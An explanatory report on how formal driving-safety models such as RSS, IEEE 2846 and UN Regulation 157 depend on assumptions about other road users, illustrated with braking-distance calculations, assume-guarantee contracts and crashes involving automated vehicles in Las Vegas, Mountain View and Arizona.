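Here *v* is the speed of the car behind and *u* the speed of the car in front. The car in front brakes as hard as the model allows, at *B*. The car behind takes *ρ* seconds to respond and, in the worst case, accelerates at *a* during that time. It then brakes at *b*, the least braking it can be relied on to produce. The first two terms are the distance the car behind covers before braking, the third is its braking distance, and the last is the braking distance of the car in front. If the result is negative, the formula sets it to zero.

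Suppose both cars are travelling at 20 metres per second (45 miles per hour), the ego vehicle is behind, its response time is half a second, and it may accelerate at 2 metres per second squared during that time.

| Ego vehicle's braking, *b* | Braking of the car in front, *B* | Distance required |
|---|---|---|
| 6 m/s² | 6 m/s² | 14 m |
| 6 m/s² | 8 m/s² | 22 m |
| 6 m/s² | 10 m/s² | 27 m |
| 4 m/s² | 8 m/s² | 40 m |
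| 2 m/s² (ice under the ego vehicle only) | 8 m/s² | 96 m |

At 20 metres per second, the Highway Code's two-second gap is 40 metres. The gap required by the Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) model can be much shorter or much longer, depending on two numbers that the model does not set.

At each step, the ego vehicle may take any action that would still leave a safe distance if the car in front braked at *B*. If no such action exists, it brakes. It does not hit the car in front, because it had enough room to stop at the last safe moment and has been braking since. The software has to check only one step ahead, which makes the rule practical for a runtime monitor. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) reports a proof in the theorem prover KeYmaera X that cars following the longitudinal part of RSS do not collide.

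The proof takes as given *B*, the hardest that the vehicle in front can brake, but nobody can measure it from the car behind. Koopman, Osyk and Weast (2019), in *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World*, point out that *B* can rise with better brakes, different tyres, low tyre pressure or a driver with strong legs. Most vehicles are not designed to brake at more than about 10 metres per second squared, but some on public roads probably can. German rules let a system assume that vehicles in front brake at no more than 10 metres per second squared, according to a presentation by the engineering standards body IEEE (2022). The ego vehicle's own braking is uncertain too, since worn brakes, a puddle or a downhill slope can reduce it.

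Koopman, Osyk and Weast, one of whom worked for Mobileye's parent company Intel, also found that the formula fails in an edge case. Suppose a car that brakes at 8 metres per second squared follows a lorry that can manage only 4, with the other figures as before. The formula gives a distance of zero because the car's stopping point is well behind the lorry's. But the car gains nearly 2 metres on the lorry before slowing to the same speed, so it would hit the lorry before stopping. Their corrected formula also checks the gap when the two speeds match.

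They handle the uncertainty by dividing the operational design domain into many small ones, such as dry level road and icy hill, each with its own limits. They chose not to put probability distributions into the formula because that would give up much of the benefit of a proof. The proof holds within each small domain, and the remaining risk is that the car has misjudged which domain it is in.

### Cutting in, pulling out and hidden traffic

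Under RSS, two cars are in danger only when they are too close both lengthways and sideways. Who has to act depends on which of these distances became unsafe last. If the cars were already in line and the gap between them shrank, the car behind must brake. If they were side by side and one began to move towards the other, that car must stop moving sideways. A car may therefore cut in only if it leaves a full following distance for the car behind it.

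This rule is demanding. Suppose an automated car doing 100 kilometres per hour wants to move in front of a driver doing 130, who will react within a second and brake at 6 metres per second squared or more. If the automated car might brake at up to 8, RSS requires a gap of about 97 metres. The lane-change formula in Regulation 157 requires only 43 to 51 metres at the same speeds, because it does not allow for the automated car braking hard just after changing lanes.

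At a junction, the situation is safe if the car without priority can still stop before it enters the main road, if it is already in front and the driver with priority has room to stop behind it, or if the two cars cannot reach the crossing point at the same time. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues say a car without priority should be able to merge as long as the other driver can stop in time, which they consider crucial in dense traffic.

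RSS therefore permits a car to pull out and make another driver brake, which the Highway Code advises against. In the junction example, a driver doing 30 miles per hour who reacts within a second and brakes at 6 metres per second squared can stop in 28 metres, so on these figures the ego vehicle may pull out 28 metres in front of her. If it then accelerates normally, she has to brake at about 2 metres per second squared. The manoeuvre avoids a crash and satisfies RSS, but it breaks every version of the rule about making others brake.

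A driver who has priority must still avoid a crash if possible. For example, if a car has run a red light and is stuck in the junction, a driver with a green light must stop if there is room.

Hidden traffic shows most clearly why the model needs limits. A car leaving a car park beside a tall building can see only part of the road. However slowly it pulls out, a hidden vehicle could be going fast enough to make the manoeuvre dangerous, so the car could never leave without assuming some limit on that vehicle's speed. RSS lets it assume that hidden vehicles keep below some maximum, based on the speed limit and conditions with a reasonable margin. With a clear view of 50 metres, and drivers who react and brake as in the last example, the car can safely pull out if nobody is going faster than about 43 miles per hour. A driver doing 60 is what the paper calls an "unreasonable situation", which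 the car need not prepare for.

### Whether RSS prevents crashes or only blame

RSS guarantees that the ego vehicle will not cause a crash, but not that it will never be in one. Sogokon and colleagues note that critics have objected to this focus. Amnon Shashua, Mobileye's chief executive and one of the model's authors, spoke openly about blame. Xconomy's *Mobileye Sets Safety-Based Rules of the Road for Self-Driving Tech* (2018) quotes him as saying that suppliers and manufacturers would be liable after a crash and that the industry needed a model that "clarifies the notion of blame".

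In *Blame-Free Robotaxi Crashes Are Still Crashes*, Koopman explains what can go wrong when blame becomes the measure of safety. If a robotaxi brakes harder than people expect, human drivers may keep running into the back of it. It might have twice as many crashes as a human driver, and its passengers would be hurt, even though it was never at fault. Koopman also acknowledges that it seems unfair to count a crash against a company whose car did not cause it, and that there might be far fewer crashes if every car were a robotaxi that was never at fault. He would publish both total crashes and at-fault crashes, so that people could see whether robotaxis had made the roads safer or had only shifted the blame to human drivers.

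Shashua (2017), in *Paving the Way Toward Safer Roads for All*, rejected the charge that RSS exists to protect manufacturers. He wrote that human judgement includes avoiding accidents as well as blame, and that RSS does not let a car cause a collision just because it has right of way. A car may break traffic law to escape a crash, for instance by crossing a solid line, provided it does not cause another. It may not choose a lesser crash over a worse one, because it could misjudge which is worse. In the revised version of the RSS paper, the model itself requires the ego vehicle to take evasive action if another driver fails to respond properly and a safe way out exists.

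This reply answers the simplest form of the objection, since a car that follows RSS cannot let an avoidable crash happen. But the evasive rule assumes that the other driver will carry on as she is, and it only requires the car to try to avoid a crash, whereas the rest of the model guarantees a result. The paper also describes a crash for which RSS holds nobody responsible. The ego vehicle follows another car at a safe distance, that car swerves at the last moment, and a stationary vehicle appears straight ahead. At 30 metres per second, with braking of 10 metres per second squared, the ego vehicle would need about 45 metres to stop, even if it responded instantly. According to the paper, drivers on busy motorways often keep less than that, so RSS lets the ego vehicle assume that the car in front is keeping a safe distance. When that assumption fails, the ego vehicle hits the stationary vehicle.

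In the Five AI paper, Koopman and colleagues instead criticised the model as too cautious. They said Mobileye's blame-free formula would hold a car to 10 to 15 miles per hour near a child and parked cars. A rough calculation shows where such a figure could come from. A car that responds in half a second and brakes at 6 metres per second squared needs about 5 metres to stop from 12 miles per hour, 11 metres from 20 and 16 metres from 25. If a child might step out 5 metres ahead, the car has to travel at about 12 miles per hour or less to stop in time. At 25 miles per hour, it would reach the child before it started braking.

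Mobileye uses much the same street to explain its safety method, RSS, and largely agrees with the critics about how people drive there. It says the safest car would pass the parked vehicles very slowly, but no human drives that way because society accepts some risk to keep traffic moving. Mobileye wants regulators to define that "reasonable risk" formally by setting the parameters in RSS.

The original version of the paper said that a child could be hidden between parked cars and that a car must be prepared for the worst. The revised version lets the car assume that a hidden pedestrian will not step out in front of it. Mobileye's *AVs and the Drive for Pedestrian Safety* still says that RSS takes account of pedestrians who suddenly appear from between two parked cars. Both statements can be true if the car slows somewhat and assumes that most pedestrians will not step out. But changing this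 one assumption raises the permitted speed from a crawl to near normal, and the proof is equally valid at either speed.

### IEEE 2846 and the missing values

IEEE published standard 2846 in April 2022 to make assumptions about other road users explicit. It covers "safety-related models", which include motion planners and the programs that check them. For a set of common situations, it lists the quantities such a model must limit when it represents "reasonably foreseeable" behaviour. The standard defines this as behaviour that is technically possible and "with a credible or measurable rate of occurrence".

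| Situation | Examples of what the developer must consider |
|---|---|
| Following another road user | The hardest they may brake |
| Driving beside someone | Their greatest sideways speed and acceleration, and longest response time |
| Driving with someone behind as well as in front | The follower's greatest acceleration, least braking and longest response time |
| Pedestrian or cyclist crossing | Their greatest speed, how sharply they may turn, and longest response time |
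| Junction with a clear view | Other users' greatest and least braking, how sharply they may turn, and longest response time |

The standard's row on a driver behind the vehicle contains most of the assumptions needed for a rule against making another driver slow down. A developer who follows the standard must consider how late that driver might react and how weakly they might brake. The situations at junctions also allow for drivers who ignore a signal or give up their right of way.

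However, the IEEE presentation gives these limits as symbols without values, and the standard has no pass mark for any situation. In the studies listed in the accompanying research review, pedestrians at a crossing without signals walked at 1.5 metres per second on average, while the highest speed for a jaywalker at a junction was 12.4 metres per second, about as fast as anyone has ever run. If the ego vehicle takes two seconds to pass, it must account for people within 3 metres of its path at the slower speed and within about 25 metres at the faster one. The presentation's claim that only IEEE 2846 provides a framework for acceptable risk seems too strong, since two developers could follow the standard and choose such different figures.

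The standard also excludes errors in perception and prediction, and it does not guarantee the safety of the whole system. A later IEEE recommended practice, 3321-2024, advises developers on which situations apply, how to update assumptions as a situation changes, and how to find and validate the missing values. According to IEEE's catalogue of standards, the first amendment, 2846a-2025, adds situations with lane changes and more types of road user. The catalogue lists the amendment as approved, but the responsible working group's page still lists it as pending publication.

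### The driver models in Regulation 157

Regulation 157 addresses the problem by specifying which crashes the ego vehicle must avoid. When another car cuts in front of a vehicle using an automated lane keeping system, that vehicle must avoid a crash if a competent and careful human driver could have done so. Its designers need not guarantee that it will avoid a crash that such a driver could not.

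Guidance annexed to the regulation gives figures for this driver. He starts to notice a cut-in when the other car strays more than 0.375 metres from its normal line. He takes 0.4 seconds to recognise the danger and another 0.75 seconds to start braking. His braking then builds up over 0.6 seconds to 0.774 g, or about 7.6 metres per second squared. If he is closing on the other car at 10 metres per second, the gap shrinks by 11.5 metres before he starts braking. Some of these values came from Japanese traffic data and a driving simulator, so they may not describe careful drivers everywhere.

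A second model in the guidance, developed by researchers at the European Commission, represents a driver who looks further ahead. It grades how risky a gap is instead of calling it safe or unsafe, and the driver brakes gently as the risk grows. This driver avoids some crashes that a driver who waits for a clear danger would not, so the choice of model changes which crashes count as preventable.

The regulation itself also contains a simple test. The automated car must avoid a collision if the time to collision, measured as the other car enters its lane, satisfies:

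time to collision > closing speed ÷ (2 × 6) + 0.35 seconds

The limit corresponds to braking at 6 metres per second squared after a delay of 0.35 seconds. At a closing speed of 10 metres per second, it is just under 1.2 seconds, or 12 metres, so the test does not cover a driver who swerves in 8 metres ahead. The other car's sideways movement must also have been visible for at least 0.72 seconds.

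The great advantage of this method is that a test oracle can apply it, because every quantity in the formula is measurable. But it covers only what the automated car does when someone cuts in front of it. When the automated car cuts in, the regulation has to include figures for the reaction time and braking of the driver behind, and these are assumptions of the same kind as those in RSS.

### What a driver will probably do

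A developer can also try to predict behaviour with a *learned predictor*, usually a neural network trained on recordings of traffic. It takes a map and the last few seconds of everyone's movements and produces several possible paths for each road user, each with a probability. The planner then looks for a manoeuvre that works well given the likely paths. Manas and colleagues also review "norm-aware" predictors, which take traffic rules into account.

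Prediction lets a car drive much as people do. If nearly everyone at a certain slip road moves over to let traffic in, a predictor can learn this, whereas a fixed worst-case assumption treats that road like any other. Engineers can also check predictions against what drivers actually did.

Relying on a prediction is risky in the rare cases when it is wrong. If a predictor is right 999 times in 1,000 when it forecasts that an approaching driver will slow down, a taxi that relies on this forecast 50 times a day will be wrong about once every 20 days. A fleet of 1,000 such taxis will be wrong about 50 times a day. Most of these errors will be harmless if the taxi detects the error in time and has somewhere to go, but the planner cannot determine from the probability alone whether those conditions will be met.

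The simplest prediction is that all road users will keep their current speed. *Vision Zero* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2018) gives an example of how this can fail. Many emergency braking systems act when the time to collision falls below about two seconds. If one car is travelling at 10 metres per second and the car in front at 9.99, the system acts only when they are 2 centimetres apart. At 3 centimetres it would still treat the situation as safe, although even light braking by the car in front would cause a crash.

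RSS only partly avoids the need to predict human behaviour, although Mobileye, which considers such prediction unwieldy, presents RSS as a way to avoid it. RSS does not have to forecast whether the car in front will brake, but somebody still has to decide how hard it might, and a sensible answer depends on data about how people and their cars behave. In practice, prediction and RSS can work together: a predictor can choose a comfortable manoeuvre, and a monitor based on worst cases can reject it if it relies too heavily on the forecast being right.

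### Drivers who respond to the ego vehicle

An ordinary predictor forecasts what other drivers will do, and the automated vehicle plans around that forecast as if its own actions would not change it. But whether an approaching driver slows down often depends on whether the automated vehicle has started to move. *Interactive models* include this dependence. Many use ideas from game theory, which studies how people choose when the result depends on each other's choices.

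| | She slows down | She keeps her speed |
|---|---|---|
| **Ego vehicle pulls out** | It merges and she loses a second or two | Crash |
| **Ego vehicle waits** | Both lose time | She passes and the ego vehicle loses time |

Game theorists call this kind of situation "chicken". It has two stable outcomes. In each, one driver goes, the other gives way, and neither could do better by changing only their own choice. The payoffs do not determine which outcome occurs. Drivers settle it with priority rules, with eye contact, or by edging forward to see what the other does.

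The best argument for interactive models is that they can represent an ego vehicle edging forward to find out whether another driver will make room. The ego vehicle can move ahead by half a metre and still stop if she does not make room. Under a worst-case model, it can infer almost nothing from her slowing down, because she might accelerate again.

A planner may take advantage of another driver if its model predicts that she will always brake to avoid a crash, since braking is better for her than crashing. The planner can then pull out in front of her whenever she is physically able to stop. Even the courteous planner of Sun and colleagues relied on the other driver responding well, and a driver looking at her phone does not respond.

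Interactive models are also hard to validate. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argue that a simulator may match reality for one version of the driving software and fail for the next, because the new version occasionally does something odd that confuses people, and nobody recorded how people react to it. Interactive models have the same problem. The more a model depends on people's reactions to the ego vehicle, the more each change to that vehicle weakens the evidence for the model.

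### Contracts, and how two cars can keep them and crash

Whatever a developer assumes, the assumption should be written down next to the promise that depends on it. An *assume-guarantee contract* does this. It has the form:

if the assumption holds → the guarantee holds

A car's contract might state that if no approaching vehicle exceeds 40 miles per hour, the car will never make anyone brake harder than 1 metre per second squared. Sogokon and colleagues report that Fremont, Sangiovanni-Vincentelli and Seshia argue that specifications for automated vehicles need such assumptions because a vehicle's surroundings are uncertain and uncontrolled. Contracts also help engineers divide the work, since one team can rely on another's guarantee without studying that team's software.

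In logic, a statement of the form "if A then B" is true whenever A is false. So if a driver breaks the contract's assumption by approaching at 45 miles per hour, the car satisfies the contract whatever it does. Even if it pulled out a car's length in front of her, a test oracle that checked only the contract would record a pass, and a count of contract violations would not include the case.

Two vehicles can go wrong together in the same way. Suppose automated cars A and B approach a narrow bridge from opposite ends, with these contracts:

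A: if B yields → no collision

B: if A yields → no collision

Neither car yields, and they meet head-on. Each car's assumption that the other would yield was false, so neither broke its contract. Before the crash, each developer could have produced a valid proof that its software was correct. If both contracts had assumed that the other car would go first, the cars would have waited at opposite ends of the bridge indefinitely.

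To prevent this, each car must guarantee what the other's contract assumes. If the signs at the bridge give B priority, then A's contract must include a promise to yield to B, and B may rely on that promise. In RSS, each driver may likewise assume that the others will make the proper response, and Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that no collisions occur if all road users comply. Human drivers have made no such promise, so the ego vehicle has to monitor whether they are behaving as it assumes. Its contract must also specify what it will do if they are not, as RSS does with the duty to take evasive action.

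### Why a cautious car may never merge

Assuming as little as possible about other road users avoids empty guarantees, but it can leave the ego vehicle stuck at a busy junction. The table below uses the junction example, in which the ego vehicle accelerates at 2 metres per second squared to join a road where traffic moves at 30 miles per hour. If *q* vehicles arrive each second at random, the average wait for a gap of *T* seconds is (e^(*qT*) − 1 − *qT*) ÷ *q*.

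| What the developer assumes about the next driver | Gap needed | Average wait, 900 vehicles an hour | Average wait, 1,800 vehicles an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| She reacts in a second and brakes at 3 m/s² | 25 m | Under 1 second | About 1 second |
| She keeps a steady speed | 45 m | 2 seconds | 5 seconds |
| She may accelerate at 3 m/s² until the ego vehicle reaches 30 mph | 112 m | 20 seconds | 2 minutes |

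Even the most cautious assumption in the table is milder than the worst case, in which the driver could accelerate indefinitely and no gap would be large enough.

Real traffic in a busy lane is also more regular than random arrivals. If every driver at 30 miles per hour keeps exactly the two-second gap that the Code recommends for faster roads, the spaces between cars are about 27 metres long. Even an ego vehicle that assumes only that the next driver will keep a steady speed can never pull out. One that assumes the driver will brake firmly barely can, if we ignore the vehicle's own length. The more consistently drivers on the main road keep the recommended gap, the more the ego vehicle depends on one of them making room for it.

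Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues deny that RSS makes cars too defensive, and say that their software drives naturally through complex situations, including one where two streams of traffic cross while merging. This is some evidence, but it comes from the model's designers and depends on the parameter values they chose. Since RSS allows a car to pull out wherever the next driver can stop, it should handle dense traffic better than a rule that forbids making other drivers slow down at all.

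Recordings suggest that human drivers constantly rely on each other to cooperate. The lane changes studied by Mattas and colleagues and by Esterle and colleagues often left less room behind than the formal rules require. Many of these manoeuvres would presumably have ended badly if the drivers behind had been unwilling to adjust.

Both studies measured the gaps people took, which is only indirect evidence about yielding. When one driver squeezes in, the other may have chosen to slow down or been forced to. The figures also leave out drivers who looked for a gap and gave up. A developer who wants to count on drivers making room needs to know how often they do so at a particular kind of junction, for a particular size of gap, and for a driverless car.

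## How an unstated assumption undermines a safety argument

Developers can write a rule for pulling out without knowing how often other drivers make room. They pick a figure for how drivers react, prove that the rule is safe if the figure is right, and test the car against the rule. The figure is then part of the argument that the car is safe, even if nobody states it.

### The argument in Five AI's slides

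Iain Whiteside of Five AI, the company that published the proposal for a Digital Highway Code, outlined such an argument in 2019, in the slides available as Connected Places Catapult's *towards a digital highway code*. Written out in full, it runs as follows:

1. Inside its operational design domain, the system follows the Digital Highway Code.
2. The code defines safe driving, so a vehicle that follows it will not crash or cause others to crash.
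3. The system detects when it leaves the domain.
4. It then reaches a *minimal risk condition*, such as a stop at the roadside, which is safe.
5. Therefore, the system is safe.

In the slides, Whiteside presents this as only part of a safety argument. It is a sensible outline, because a developer can see from each premise what evidence to collect. But "will not crash" has a footnote that reads "based on a model of other drivers".

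The footnote makes the premise about safe driving conditional: a vehicle that follows the code will not crash *if other drivers behave as the model describes*. To reach its conclusion, the argument now also needs the premise that other drivers do behave that way, which the outline doesn't include. Evidence for this premise would have to come from studying people, whereas the evidence for the other premises comes mostly from studying the car and the code.

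Suppose the code lets the ego vehicle pull out 25 metres in front of a driver doing 30 miles per hour, because the model describes a driver who reacts within one second and brakes at 3 metres per second squared. The developer proves that no collision can follow, and a test oracle confirms that the ego vehicle never takes a smaller gap. But if an approaching driver takes two seconds to react, she is about 2 metres away when she starts to brake, and she hits the ego vehicle while travelling about 18 miles per hour faster than it.

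The ego vehicle obeyed every rule at the junction, and the reasoning in the proof contains no mistake. But the proof relies on the premise that every driver reacts within a second, and some do not. Logicians call such an argument *valid*, because its conclusion follows from its premises, but not *sound*, because a premise is false.

Simulation may not reveal the problem either. If the simulated drivers come from the same model that the proof uses, they all react within a second, and the ego vehicle will pass a million simulated junction tests. The proof and the simulation are then not independent evidence, because a wrong reaction time in the model undermines both.

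Detecting the edge of the operational design domain would not have helped. The slides give the example of fog, which takes a scene outside the domain. But developers usually describe domains by roads, speeds and weather, so a car facing a slow-reacting driver on a clear day is still inside its domain, and this check would not make it stop. The minimal risk condition also depends on other people, because a car stopped in a traffic lane is safe only if the drivers behind notice it in time.

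Developers also have a reason to choose an optimistic model. Whiteside wanted the code to define good driving, which includes keeping traffic moving, as well as safe driving. According to the slides, this is in tension with reducing risk. A developer can ease that tension by assuming quicker reactions or harder braking, without changing the wording of the rule.

### Assumptions that nobody wrote down

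Road safety relied on unwritten assumptions long before anyone automated a car. MISRA, a consortium that publishes guidelines for safety-related vehicle software, has a working group studying what it calls the "undocumented safety argument" for existing roads. The argument is presumably that authorities approve vehicles and test drivers, engineers build roads to a standard, and the police deal with people who drive badly. Nobody has had to explain how these measures fit together, partly because human drivers make up for the gaps between them. For instance, a driver whose view is blocked by a hedge leans forward, which an automated car cannot do, or edges out. The engineer who laid out the junction may have relied on drivers doing this without thinking about it.

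Roger Rivett, an automotive safety specialist, has worked on this problem for several years. In the University of York's *Beyond vehicle safety*, he says that the safety arguments required by automotive standards cover only the current development, but should cover the whole vehicle and all its interactions. *The Bigger Picture of Safety on Roads* (Monkhouse, Rivett and Blackburn, 2025) adds that self-driving vehicles affect the implicit argument for the whole road system, which in turn affects the safety argument for each vehicle. People may have documented some of the assumptions involved and overlooked others.

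MISRA's *Safety assurance argument context for automated driving* (2024), which Rivett co-wrote, sketches a possible written argument. It divides the claim that personal road transport does not harm people into three parts, covering the vehicle, its occupants, and the road network with its supporting services. Even if all three parts hold, the overall claim could still fail, because one organisation may have made a false assumption about another's work. No organisation is responsible for checking these assumptions.

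This structure has no separate claim about other drivers. The white paper treats them as part of the physical environment, along with the weather. This is reasonable, since a manufacturer cannot promise anything on their behalf. But a developer could easily describe that environment in detail, down to the width of the lanes, and leave out how people drive in it.

A minor crash in Las Vegas involved an omission of this kind. On 8 November 2017, a driverless shuttle made by the French company Navya began carrying passengers around a short loop downtown, and a delivery lorry hit it the same day. The National Transportation Safety Board, the US federal agency that investigates transport accidents, gives the official account in a brief, *Low-Speed Collision Between Truck-Tractor and Autonomous Shuttle, Las Vegas, Nevada* (2019). The shuttle's sensors detected the lorry 45 metres away, as it was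 reversing towards an alley, and the shuttle began to slow at 30 metres. Navya had programmed the shuttle to stop 3 metres from any obstacle in its path, and it stopped at about that distance. The lorry kept moving, although the attendant and passengers waved at the driver. Its front tyre struck the shuttle 11 seconds after the shuttle had stopped, but nobody was hurt.

The lorry driver had seen the shuttle and assumed it would stop a "reasonable" distance away. He then looked in the other direction and waited for a pedestrian to clear the alley. The police cited him for improper backing because the alley was one-way and he was entering it from the wrong end.

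According to Fortune (2017), city officials said that the shuttle "did what it was supposed to do". It had followed its programming, but that does not show the programming was good enough. The NTSB found that the probable cause was the lorry driver reversing into the alley and expecting the shuttle to leave him room to finish. Stopping 3 metres away is safe if the lorry is parked, but if it is still reversing, its driver must also notice the shuttle and stop. The NTSB's brief describes the 3-metre rule but mentions no assumption about what the other driver would do. A person driving the shuttle would probably have stopped further back, or used those 11 seconds to sound the horn or reverse.

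### Assumptions that someone wrote down but that were false

A stated assumption can still be false. Developers who follow IEEE 2846 have to consider limits on other people's behaviour, but some drivers will exceed any limit that leaves the car able to move. Jack Weast, of Intel and Mobileye, acknowledged this at a safety symposium in York in 2020. According to *Safety Systems* (2020), the newsletter of the Safety-Critical Systems Club (SCSC), he said that overly defensive algorithms could make a vehicle stop so often that it caused intolerable congestion. His team's more flexible algorithm made the vehicle more useful, but it could not prevent every collision when others behaved unexpectedly, such as by driving at 70 mph in a 35 mph zone.

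If the developer has written down an assumed maximum speed for other vehicles, a regulator can compare it with speeds measured on that road at different times of day. This makes the assumption much easier to check than an unwritten one, but it does not protect an automated car that meets a vehicle travelling faster than assumed.

One of Google's test cars met an exception at much lower speed when it hit a bus in Mountain View, California, on 14 February 2016. Google wrote the accident report for the state's Department of Motor Vehicles. The Los Angeles Times' *Video shows Google self-driving car hitting bus in Silicon Valley* (2016) recounts that the car had moved close to the right-hand kerb to turn right and found sandbags around a manhole. It let a few cars pass, then began to move left, towards the centre of its lane, to get round the sandbags. The bus was approaching from behind.

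According to CBS News' *DMV*, the left front of Google's car struck the side of the bus. The car was travelling at 2 miles per hour and the bus at 15, and nobody was injured. Google's software had predicted that the bus would yield. The company accepted some responsibility because the collision would not have happened if its car had stayed where it was.

Google could say afterwards what its car had predicted, so this assumption was explicit. But an explicit prediction protects people only if the car can still avoid a collision when the prediction is wrong. The prediction also has to suit the type of vehicle. Suppose a bus driver reacts in one second and brakes at 1.5 metres per second squared, to avoid throwing standing passengers off balance. The bus needs about 22 metres to stop from 15 miles per hour. A car whose driver reacts as quickly but brakes at 4 metres per second squared needs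 about 12. An automated car that used a single model for all vehicles could therefore rely on a bus stopping in a distance that would be uncomfortable or dangerous for its passengers.

The Google car was moving within its own lane when it hit the bus. Rule 133 of the Highway Code applies the ban on making others change speed only to lane changes. A digital code that did the same would not have covered this manoeuvre, although to the bus driver it must have looked much like a car pulling out. Botham and Ellims (2020) open *Issues with Rules for Autonomous Vehicle Safety* with the question "what is a 'lane'?" to show how hard it is to define a system's behaviour in terms that people would understand.

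Botham and Ellims ask more broadly whether a vehicle that follows the rules of the road is always operating safely, especially among human drivers. They take two well-formed rules and assess what could happen if vehicles applied them in a mix of human-driven and automated traffic. They conclude that defining how an automated vehicle should behave in such traffic raises many problems.

Two sensible rules can work badly with human drivers. Suppose one requires an automated car to keep a two-second gap, and the other requires it to slow gently to restore the gap whenever somebody cuts in. Traffic would be orderly if every car followed these rules, but human drivers on a busy motorway treat the gap as a space to move into. Each time one does, the automated car drops back, which makes the drivers behind it slow down and opens a new gap for another driver to cut into.

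### Assumptions that become false as people adapt

An assumption can also be true when a developer tests it but become false later, because people learn how automated cars behave. *Safety, complexity and automated driving* (Burton, McDermid and colleagues, 2021) describes this as a form of self-organisation, in which human road users become part of a larger system that nobody designed.

Suppose a developer finds that drivers in a city normally wait for a gap of four and a half seconds before crossing in front of another vehicle, and designs its automated cars around that figure. The cars always brake when someone pulls out, so drivers learn that a three-second gap is safe in front of one. The cars then have to brake harder and more often, and so do the drivers behind them. The measurements in the safety case no longer describe how people drive around these cars, even though the software has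 not changed. The more reliably a car brakes, the more reason drivers have to pull out in front of it. Adaptation can also improve safety, for instance if drivers learn to leave more room behind a car that tends to stop unexpectedly.

*Driver responses to encountering automated vehicles in an urban environment* (2017), by the transport research organisation TRL, describes an early test of this for the GATEway project in Greenwich. It cites earlier work in which members of the public expected pranksters to jump out in front of automated vehicles, and some foresaw opportunities to "bully" them. In TRL's trial, 60 people each made ten short drives in a simulator. They learned from an information sheet that automated vehicles avoid risk and obey traffic law, and from pictures that they could recognise one by the sensor on its roof. But the researchers programmed automated and human-driven vehicles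 to behave identically, so any difference in how participants treated them had to come from what participants believed.

In four of the drives, participants crossed a give-way junction through a stream of 20 vehicles travelling at a steady 20 miles per hour. The gaps between the vehicles grew from half a second to 6.5 seconds. Participants accepted an average gap of 4.62 seconds when automated vehicles made up 20 per cent of the traffic and 4.42 seconds when they made up 80 per cent, a difference of about 2 metres at that speed.

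The difference was statistically significant, but it is hard to interpret. Participants who trusted automated vehicles to brake should have accepted smaller gaps in front of them than in front of other vehicles, but TRL found no significant difference. Participants also pulled out in front of automated vehicles roughly in proportion to their share of the traffic. Automated vehicles made up 16 to 20 per cent of the vehicles they pulled out in front of when a fifth of the traffic was automated, and 82 or 83 per cent when four-fifths was. A mostly automated stream may have made people more confident in general, or the difference may have arisen by chance. When automated vehicles were rare, only about ten people in each condition pulled out in front of one, so the trial could easily have missed a real effect.

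In the other six drives, participants had to overtake a slow vehicle on a dual carriageway while other traffic passed in the overtaking lane. They could wait or move into a tight gap in front of an approaching vehicle.

| Approaching vehicle | Drives | Times the participant pulled out in front of it |
|---|---|---|
| Human-driven | 120 | 9 (7.5%) |
| Automated, with the sensor directly on the roof | 120 | 15 (12.5%) |
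| Automated, with the sensor on a more visible rack | 120 | 21 (17.5%) |

These figures fit the idea that people take more advantage of vehicles they can recognise as automated. But there were too few cases for a robust statistical test, and a few participants pulled out in at least four of their six drives.

The volunteers also tended to be patient and careful drivers, and few people in 2017 had experience of automated vehicles on the road. TRL called its conclusions tentative. The trial is weak evidence that drivers will not adapt, because it measured what people did after reading an information sheet. Drivers would more likely adapt after weeks of watching automated cars give way, but the simulated cars never slowed down for anyone.

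### Parts of a system that assume different things

Sometimes each assumption looks reasonable on its own, but two parts of the system depend on incompatible ones. This happened in the 2018 Uber crash in Arizona, in which the car hit a woman pushing a bicycle across the road. According to Burton and colleagues' summary of the official findings, the software classified her at different times as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle, and restarted its prediction of her path with each change. It identified the collision as unavoidable 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber's engineers had designed it not to brake in such cases, so that it would not react to false alarms. They assumed an attentive operator would take over.

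The operator was looking at her phone. Uber had also switched off the car's original emergency braking system so that it would not conflict with the software under test. The engineers were relying on the operator to watch the road, but she behaved as if the software could manage without her. The investigators noted that Uber had no adequate way to deal with the complacency that automation encourages.

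A warning at that stage would have been little help even to an attentive operator. The careful driver described in the guidance to Regulation 157 takes 1.15 seconds to recognise a danger and start braking, so she would have begun to brake 0.05 seconds before the impact. An operator who had been watching the road could have acted much earlier, but only by noticing the pedestrian without a warning.

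The Las Vegas shuttle had a similar problem with its human backup. Keolis, its operator, had told the federal regulator that trained attendants would be able to take control if necessary. But the hand-held controller, which also worked the horn, was in an enclosed compartment at one end of the shuttle. According to the NTSB, Keolis's policy was that manual control was not meant for emergencies. The NTSB listed the attendant's inability to take control as a contributing cause. Keolis later told attendants to keep the controller available throughout each trip.

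Two public authorities can also make incompatible assumptions. On British smart motorways, a red X above a lane means drivers must leave it. Burton and colleagues point out that the regulation on automated lane keeping, as it stood in 2021, did not address such signs or require a car to be able to change lanes. The motorway's operators would assume traffic was leaving the closed lane, while a car could meet every requirement for approval and stay in it. Checking the car against the lane-keeping regulation would not have revealed the conflict, because the duty to leave the lane came from a different set of rules.

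### Recording assumptions in the safety case

The obvious remedy is to record each assumption in the safety case, next to the claim that depends on it, as an assume-guarantee contract does. For the junction rule, the entry would give the reaction time and braking that the developer expects of approaching drivers, and identify the data behind those figures and the proofs and simulations that use them. A reviewer could then see that a change in reaction times would affect both the proofs and the simulations.

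The most detailed British guidance on building such a case is the University of York's *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)*, by Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues (2026). It provides reusable patterns of argument for self-driving vehicles and other autonomous systems. It divides the claim that a system is safe throughout its life into one about operation within its defined context and another about operation outside it. Within that context, the developer identifies hazardous scenarios and writes a *safe operating concept*, which specifies how the system must operate to deal with them.

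This resembles Whiteside's outline, with the safe operating concept in place of the Digital Highway Code. The main improvement is that Hawkins and colleagues mark points where the developer must separately justify trusting something the main argument relies on, such as the description of the operating context or the list of hazards. A developer who follows the guidance therefore cannot just assert that the code defines safe driving. They also have to define how the system interacts with its environment, and a natural question at that stage is how quickly other drivers react.

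The guidance has limits, most of them stated in the text. It covers work done before deployment and leaves in-service safety management to others. It also takes the definition of "sufficiently safe" as given, and does not cover the extra problems of several autonomous systems working together. Following it will prompt a developer to examine assumptions about other drivers, but the guidance cannot provide the right figures for a particular town.

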